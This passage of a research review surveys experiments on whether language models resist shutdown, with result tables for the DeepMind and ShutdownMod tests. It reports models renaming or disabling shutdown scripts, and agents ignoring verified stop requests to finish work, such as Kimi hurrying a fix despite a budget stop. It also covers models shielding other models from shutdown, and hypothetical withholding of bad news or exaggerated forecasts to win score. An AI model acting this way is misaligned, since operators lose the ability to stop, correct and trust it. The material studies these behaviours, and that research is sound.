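Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers tested each version 1,000 times and counted how often the model immediately ran the command that would shut it down.

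| Instructions | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shut down only after submitting the answers | 100% |

This measure is strict, so the 93% in the first row includes many runs in which the model tried to submit its answers early or save its work rather than sabotage its shutdown. In the second version, it sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or make it impossible to run. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three versions.

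The researchers conclude that the models resisted because their instructions conflicted, and that this test provides little evidence of a drive to survive. They don't rule out such a drive, or claim that their wording would work everywhere. In their tests, their own prompts eliminated more of the resistance than the clarified prompts from the original research group.

The last row of the table fits this explanation and the theory of shutdown incentives equally well (a new derivation). After the model has submitted its answers, shutdown can no longer interrupt its work, so its stake in shutdown is zero. The result is evidence against the model valuing survival for its own sake, but not against it trying to protect its task.

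Clarifying the instructions may also have changed the model's stake in shutdown instead of removing it. If a model treats obeying the shutdown message as part of its job, the instruction works like a larger reward for shutting down. In theory, such a reward can end resistance but give the agent a reason to cause shutdown. This test can't distinguish a model with no stake from one with a reason to cause shutdown, because the model complies by running the command that shuts it down.

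A commenter on the DeepMind post raised a related concern, that models work out that avoiding shutdown helps them finish a task. An explicit instruction outweighs that reasoning in one case, but the commenter argued that designers can't write such an instruction for every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers replied that protecting a specific task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the experiment is no evidence of such a tendency. Even the narrower motive would be enough to cause trouble for an operator trying to shut a model down.

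Another reason for caution is that the models may not have treated the threat as real. When Gemini failed to comply, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in a third of runs in the first version and 89% in the second.

### Interrupting ordinary work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, used more varied situations. They took records of an AI agent at work, inserted a shutdown request and asked a model to respond. They tested seven models on 150 programming tasks and conversations, with six kinds of request at ten points in each, or 63,000 tests in all. The model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its real operator.

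Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on another, called Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% on recorded conversations with real developers. The next table shows the Terminal-Bench 2 results. It also includes a smaller trial without the signature check, and another in which the researchers hid a shutdown request in a file that the model had to read. In that last trial, the model was supposed to keep working.

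| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped because of a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

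A stranger can easily stop a model that obeys every request. Fable 5's failure rate fell from 23% to zero once it could check signatures, which suggests that it had mostly been doubting the requests, not trying to protect its work. But doubt doesn't explain all the failures, since 61% of those in the developer conversations came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine.

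Biyani and colleagues also used another model to classify the agents' stated reasons. In 39% of the failures on Terminal-Bench 2, the agent wrote that the request looked suspicious, and in 22% it wrote that the task came first. In one case, Kimi received a warning that it had nearly used up its computing budget and must stop. It hurried to finish instead, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

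Requests to stop because the task had been cancelled led to the fewest failures on all three sets of tasks. This would be expected if the agent resists only to protect its work, because finishing a cancelled task achieves nothing. But a cancellation is also a particularly clear reason to stop, so the result fits DeepMind's explanation too.

Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which models also acted to protect other models from being shut down. The researchers suggest that the models may be copying human behaviour, avoiding harm to others in general, or showing something like solidarity. A designer would need a different remedy for each, and the compensating term, which balances an agent's reward for its own work, might not help with any of them.

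### Obedience and indifference

ShutdownMod mainly tests the first of the five requirements that Soares and colleagues set, that the agent shuts down when told to. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would get a perfect score if it manipulated its operator into never asking it to shut down. The maths tests go slightly further because they warn the model before the shutdown, which gives it a chance to interfere. Neither ShutdownMod nor the maths tests check whether a model would provoke a shutdown request that it would not otherwise have received.

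A model can also obey a shutdown instruction without being indifferent to shutdown, if it has a large stake in avoiding shutdown but gives even more weight to instructions. Such a model might act to avoid shutdown before any instruction arrives, for example by leaving bad news out of a progress report.

Researchers could measure the stake itself by letting a model give up some of its score to make shutdown more or less likely (a new derivation). The most it would give up measures its stake, and an indifferent model would give up nothing in either direction. The language-model tests by Cullen and colleagues come closest to this, since they check whether a model accepts a lower score to delay shutdown.

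The forecasting theory makes equally precise predictions that researchers could check on language models. In the example where each extra point in a forecast raises the true probability by 0.3 points, a forecaster that maximises its quadratic score reports 85%, although 70% is the only forecast that would be accurate. To test this, researchers would have to reward a model according to its score and let it learn how readers react. They could then compare its forecasts with those it makes when nobody reads them. Hudson's simulated predictors did learn to manipulate. Shutdown tests can't show whether language models would too, because a model that stops whenever its operator asks might still exaggerate a forecast to get a better score.
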